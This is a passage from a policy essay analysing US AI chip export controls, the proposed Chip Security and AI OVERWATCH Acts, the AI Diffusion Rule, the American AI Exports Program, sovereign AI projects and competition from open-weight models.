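Drawing on the same events, Susan Aaronson (2026) argues in *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption* that America's export controls are themselves fueling corruption. If a company wants to sell 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and earns a 50 percent margin, a licence is worth $1.5 billion in profit to that company. A few officials decide case by case whether to grant licences, so every applicant has a strong incentive to win their favor, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was corrupt.

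This is a serious objection to the policy as it stood in 2026, because the case-by-case review that BIS introduced for the H200 gave officials more discretion over larger sums. But it's an argument against discretion more than against controls. A rule that bars every chip above a certain score from going to China leaves officials little to sell. It also prevents sensible exceptions, and companies will design products just below the limit, as Nvidia did twice. A government has to accept some of the problems of either discretion or a fixed rule.

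Discretion doesn't explain everything that went wrong, either. Smugglers avoid the licensing office altogether, and remote access needed no licence until November 2026.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. The bill doesn't prescribe a method, but the leading proposal estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel.

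To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that no other chip can answer in its place, and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, roughly 4,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

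A smuggler could instead disconnect the chip from the internet, but BIS would at least know which chips had stopped responding. Extracting the secret key would defeat the system, though this would be hard to do for thousands of chips. The larger limitation is that verification shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so a rented chip in Malaysia would pass every test.

Nvidia objects that hackers could exploit any control mechanism built into a chip. Chinese regulators used the same fear for commercial advantage in July 2025, when they summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 and pointed to American proposals for tracking. A timing check doesn't need the power to shut a chip down, so the security worry seems overstated insofar as the law requires only location. The worry about foreign buyers is harder to dismiss, because they have to trust that Washington won't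 go on to require more. Nvidia has already built optional software that can estimate a chip's location, Reuters reported in December 2025.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, notes that the administration's AI plan calls for exploring location verification. The Center also quotes Huang's earlier claim that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that smuggling happens, so opponents can no longer say that the bill addresses a problem that doesn't exist.

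Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, acknowledges the problem but warns that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and benefit their Chinese competitors. Castro prefers targeted enforcement. Location verification could arguably serve that purpose, since it helps BIS find diverted chips without banning any currently legal sale.

### Congressional review and the AI OVERWATCH Act

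The AI OVERWATCH Act addresses the opposite case, in which the administration approves a sale that Congress thinks unwise. It borrows its procedure from the law on arms exports. Before the administration could license sales of advanced chips to China or another country of concern, it would have to notify Congress and wait 30 days. During that time, Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale.

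The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to Lawfare, the fight over it reflects a deeper struggle between Congress and the president over control of export policy. Opponents can fairly say that a president negotiating with Beijing needs to be able to offer or withhold chips without asking Congress first.

In practice, the president would keep most of that power, because he can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. The bill would therefore mainly delay and publicize sales. This would help somewhat against the corruption that Aaronson describes, because an official who has to defend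 a licence to a hostile committee will be more careful about granting it. But the review would apply only to sales to countries of concern, so it would not have covered the alleged Supermicro shipments or anything Megaspeed did in Southeast Asia.

Neither bill was law when Huang testified in December, although the politics had become much more favorable to them. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026), described members of both parties as done with Trump's "don't-rock-the-boat approach" to China.

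As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). The defense bill is a good place for these controls because a president who dislikes one provision has to veto the whole bill to stop it.

### What Chilukuri thinks Congress can pass

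Around the same time, Chilukuri set out a wider agenda in *An AI Compromise Democrats and Republicans Can Embrace*, first published in The Washington Post. Democrats had just won Congress, and many observers expected two years of deadlock with a Republican president. According to 虎嗅网's *美国中期选举后，两党的AI政策共识还剩多少？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, Chilukuri thinks divided government could instead favor modest deals, because neither party can pass its more radical bills. He proposes three such deals.

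The first is about electricity. By one estimate, American data centers will need 94 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as all the country's nuclear plants can produce, and Morgan Stanley expects roughly a third of the demand to go unmet. Voters backed local measures against data centers. As a compromise, Chilukuri proposes speeding up permits for power lines and generation while making the largest data centers, rather than households, pay for the new equipment those centers need.

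On immigration, Republicans would accept a fast track to permanent residence for AI researchers who pass a security review. An Indian with a doctorate in AI may now wait 50 years for a green card. In return, Democrats would accept higher minimum salaries and stricter enforcement of the rules for the H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Congress would also pay for better vetting of foreign researchers in sensitive fields.

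The last deal would write into law the safety promises that leading AI companies have made to the White House. It would fund federal testing of advanced models, require developers to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. It would also better protect data centers, model parameters and algorithms against theft, and such protection was one of the conditions of Chilukuri's 2025 forecast.

The summary lists no chip controls among the three deals. That may be tactical, since chip controls already had support in both parties and the obstacle was the president. Trump could also block this package, because he would have to sign it. The electricity deal probably has the best chance because it gives the industry faster permits and voters some protection from higher bills, and neither party has to give up much. Immigration looks hardest. Congress has not raised the limit on employment-based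 green cards since 1990, even though both parties said at several points that they wanted more skilled workers.

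## Winning other countries over to American AI

Limits on chip sales to China don't give other countries a reason to buy American technology. *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, which Chilukuri and Scanlon published in October 2025, is Chilukuri's fullest argument about how to give them one. China began the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the technology arm of its Belt and Road Initiative, a program to build roads, ports and other infrastructure abroad. Chinese companies have since built phone networks, data centers and surveillance systems in much of the developing world.

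Chilukuri and Scanlon worry about a repeat of the move to 4G and 5G mobile networks, when no Western supplier could match the subsidized prices of Huawei and ZTE. They think the United States starts from a better position in AI, because its companies lead in models and hold 70 percent of the world cloud market.

### What the Digital Silk Road study found

The project took 18 months and drew on documents and more than 40 interviews. Researchers visited Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which CNAS chose for their strategic importance, and spoke to officials, academics, start-ups and telecommunications companies. About ten interviews per country can show how officials think about a purchase, but not how often Chinese bids win or whether buying from Huawei changes a country's foreign policy.

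Chilukuri and Scanlon call China's Digital Silk Road "state enabled" rather than state directed, and they found no master plan behind it. Companies now lead the work, and Beijing has largely dropped the Digital Silk Road label since it became a liability abroad. The companies can charge less than their competitors because the Chinese government supports them at home, and they often bundle equipment with loans and training.

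Chilukuri and Scanlon give four reasons to compete: American companies lose sales, Chinese equipment creates openings for spying and sabotage, foreign revenue pays for Chinese research, and surveillance technology helps autocrats. The evidence for spying includes a case at the African Union's headquarters, which Chinese firms built and equipped. In 2018, staff discovered that the building had been sending data to Shanghai every night for more than five years. Huawei reinvests over 20 percent of its revenue in research, compared with roughly 8 percent at Apple and 14 percent at Google. The argument about autocracy is weaker, and Chilukuri and Scanlon concede that the effect of a camera network depends on the laws that govern its use.

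Warnings about Chinese spying matter little to some buyers, which may be the most useful finding. Certain officials told the researchers, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had already damaged Washington's credibility on the subject. Warnings about Huawei won't win many contracts from such officials, so American companies have to compete on price, financing and quality.

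### Kenya

Chilukuri and Scanlon's study of Kenya draws on a week of interviews there. Kenya has dealt with both Chinese and American companies. In 2019 it signed an agreement with Huawei worth about $172 million, financed with cheap Chinese credit, for a data center and smart-city systems at Konza, outside Nairobi. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion package built around a geothermal data center at Olkaria. The data center was to start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt.

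G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. Chilukuri and Scanlon recommend offering similar bargains more widely. Any country could ask for a technology partnership with the United States. It would receive faster approvals and financial support in return for protecting intellectual property, improving its cybersecurity and removing Chinese-linked infrastructure.

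The Olkaria plan also shows why announcements are poor evidence of who is winning. Kenya's electricity demand peaks at around 2.4 gigawatts, and the full data center would need about two-fifths of that. The project would therefore need funding for power plants and power lines as well as chips.

Much of the study's advice is therefore about money. Chilukuri and Scanlon want Congress to raise the lending limit of the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects in developing countries, from $60 billion to $240 billion. Congress raised it to $205 billion in December 2025. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee more lending. The G7 countries promised $600 billion for infrastructure abroad, and by Chilukuri and Scanlon's count the United States has mobilized only a tenth of that.

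They also want specially trained technology diplomats, and embassies that track when a country will need to replace its networks so that an American or allied bid is ready in time. Tracking replacement dates would cost almost nothing and might matter more than some of the grander proposals, since a ministry that has just bought a network won't buy another for years.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It set terms for nearly every country's access to advanced AI chips and put all four countries in the CNAS study in the middle tier.

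| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Kenya, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland | Capped |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Effectively barred |

The caps limited total processing performance, the score BIS also applies to single chips. A Tier 2 country could import 790 million points' worth between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the cap. A company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

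American cloud companies had the easiest route. Once approved, they could build in Tier 2 countries without using up the national cap, provided they kept at least half their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Olkaria's first 100 megawatts would power about 70,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. A Kenyan company without special status could not have built a data center that large, but it would have fit within Microsoft's 7 percent limit if Microsoft owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide.

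The best argument for the rule was that its national caps limited how many chips a third country had available for smuggling to China or renting to Chinese labs. The rule also kept the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries, and gave other governments a reason to adopt American security standards.

Critics said the rule would drive partners to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made this argument in February 2025, warning that customers in Tier 2 countries would doubt whether they could get enough American chips. The rule even divided the European Union, ranking Poland and Portugal below France and Germany. The charge was exaggerated for chips, because Huawei couldn't meet demand in China, let alone replace Nvidia in a hundred countries. It is more convincing for the rest of the AI stack, because a second-tier government can download a Chinese model immediately.

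The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

Chilukuri and Scanlon call the rule, along with other American efforts, "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". They cite its clear and broadly consistent criteria as a model for the partnerships they propose, and say that any successor should offer access to advanced technologies in general, not just AI chips. Their support for publishing the conditions of access doesn't imply support for the tiers or the size of the caps. They also warn that Washington can't ask countries to escape Chinese leverage while using its own leverage through rapidly shifting tariffs and export controls.

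### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration tried promoting American AI exports instead. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell the whole AI stack as a package. Consortia of companies propose which chips, data centers, models, security and applications to offer particular countries. The Commerce Department works with other departments to choose among the proposals. The winners can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but they still have to comply with export controls.

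The department invited proposals in March 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) calls the result a dual-track policy, in which Washington promotes American AI packages while tightening its review of chip exports. The two tracks can conflict, since a consortium may win federal backing for a data center and then wait months for permission to ship the chips.

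A more basic problem is that many governments don't want to buy everything from one country. About 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon. Governments elsewhere have responded by demanding "AI sovereignty".

### Sovereignty and self-sufficiency

In *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, Scanlon and Chilukuri describe AI sovereignty as a country's reasonable desire to develop, deploy and govern AI on its own terms. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) similarly defines it as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. Self-sufficiency is much more demanding because it would require a country to make its own chips, models and data centers. No country does all of this. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese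 factories and Dutch chipmaking machines.

A hospital system that runs a foreign model on its own servers, under its own privacy rules, has considerable sovereignty but very little self-sufficiency. Not all governments distinguish between them. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. The Trump administration says real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. Scanlon and Chilukuri call this attempt to redefine the word clever but inadequate, and propose that the Exports Program make four commitments instead.

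Governments want to keep sensitive data away from both Beijing and Washington. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data, and Chatham House finds this worry among middle powers. Scanlon and Chilukuri propose confidential computing, which keeps the customer's data encrypted until it reaches a sealed area of the processor. Before releasing the key, the customer's software checks a signed report from the chip on what code is running there. The cloud company can then process the data but can't read it, so it has no readable data to hand over. This costs more than ordinary cloud service, and they suggest that the program pay part of the difference for fields such as health and defense.

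Laws that keep data inside a country can put that data at risk. Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled two of the three data centers in Amazon's Emirati region, and local data rules had limited the use of backups abroad.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Scanlon and Chilukuri want the program to offer American open-weight models, once tested for dangerous capabilities, to countries that will accept weaker performance in return for control. Closed models would remain available to trusted markets.

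Consortia would have a better chance of federal financing if they had credible local partners. In Honduras, for example, the Californian company MeetKai worked through the state telephone company, Hondutel.

Confidential computing prevents an American provider from reading a ministry's data, but the provider can still shut down the ministry's account, on its own initiative or on Washington's orders. The resilience argument has a similar gap. Scanlon and Chilukuri say that sovereignty is "continuity under crisis" rather than control over where the data is stored. That redefinition fits a war with Iran better than a dispute with the United States, and it also suits American cloud companies. Of the four commitments, openness gives the most protection against being cut off, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the supplier does.

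### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon built the Sovereign AI Index to find out what governments were doing about sovereign AI. A project qualifies if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data. The methodology, published as CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), excludes the United States and China. The first edition, from April 2026, listed 139 projects. According to Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, fifty of them were for language models, and many of those started from open-weight models. By August the index listed 184 projects.

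The number of projects is a good measure of political interest but a poor measure of capacity. An Emirati cloud with a $3.54 billion budget and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips counts as one project, and so does a $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town. Japan and the Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the investment governments have disclosed. The disclosed figures include plans and statements of intent as well as money already spent.

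Over three-fifths of the projects in the index list a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies are involved in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. A country that builds a national data center to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. CNAS describes this as moving the dependence from one layer of the stack to another.

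Models are easier to replace. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose which model they started from, and 14 of those used Llama, made by the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but had reached six countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen appears in five: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates. Since most projects don't disclose a base model, the actual Chinese share could be quite different.

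About 40 percent of the model projects train a model from scratch. Most of these models are small, but they can be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### Open-weight models and China's draft export controls

Chinese companies give away models that are good enough to win users from American companies that charge for theirs. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Beijing tolerates the practice partly as a hedge against American limits on compute, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

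An article in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the subsidized telecommunications equipment of twenty years ago, a nearly free product that leads customers to adopt the rest of the Chinese technology stack. The comparison is only partly right, because replacing a national phone network takes years, whereas a developer can often switch an application to another model in weeks. A model on a country's own servers also need not send any data to China, though it can still reproduce Chinese censorship or write insecure code that nobody notices.

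Washington gave the Chinese models some help in June 2026 when it placed Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. These were the first export controls on a frontier model rather than on chips, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, and the government later removed them. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese lab, was soon advertising frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". At a CNAS panel in June, former White House official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The index can't yet confirm this because its data end in June.

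China then raised doubts about its own supply by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for later open-source exports. Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*, reports that the list ranges from model weights to chip designs and that public comments closed on November 15.

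Chilukuri responded with CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models and considers what it means for AI sovereignty. That caution is warranted, since the Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't cutting off access to its open models now but is making clear that it can.

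Even that would change how a country weighs building on Qwen. Beijing can't take back open weights that people have already downloaded, but it can withhold the next model. With AI improving this fast, a ministry stuck on a 2026 model would be well behind by 2028. American open-weight models carry the same risk, since Meta or Google could stop releasing them for commercial reasons alone.

### Can a country be sovereign on American chips?

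A country can download a model for free, but it needs chips to run it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 GB at one byte each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so just holding the model takes at least 20 of them, or three eight-chip servers costing about $1 million in total. Serving a whole civil service would take many more. In South Korea, a consortium trained A.X K1 from scratch to reduce reliance on foreign models, using up to 1,536 H200s for about 73 days.

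If sovereignty means complete independence, it is incompatible with American control over chips, but under Scanlon and Chilukuri's looser definition the two can coexist with some friction. A country doesn't need Washington's permission to keep using chips it has already installed, and its government decides which models to run on them and whose data to use. But it can't decide whether it will get the next generation of chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access may also limit which customers it can serve, so a Malaysian official could fairly say that American law governs data centers in Malaysia.

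Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon partly answer this objection. In CNAS's August update, they write that full adoption of the American stack abroad is "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal, and that the United States should aim to be the partner that other countries choose for building their own capability. They say this requires making access to American technology more predictable, transparent and reliable.

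Predictability is the hardest of these to reconcile with the export-control half of Chilukuri's position. Controls that never changed would soon stop working, as the rewrites of 2023 and November 2026 showed, but every change gives foreign buyers reason to worry that the terms may shift again after they have spent the money. An article in Lawfare (2026) attributes much of the interest in sovereign AI to the fear that Washington will change the rules or use other countries' dependence as leverage.

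Washington could reduce the fear by promising that new rules will apply only to new sales. A government planning a ten-year data center could then rely on the terms it signed. But the promise would also let any Chinese lab already renting those chips keep using them until they wore out.
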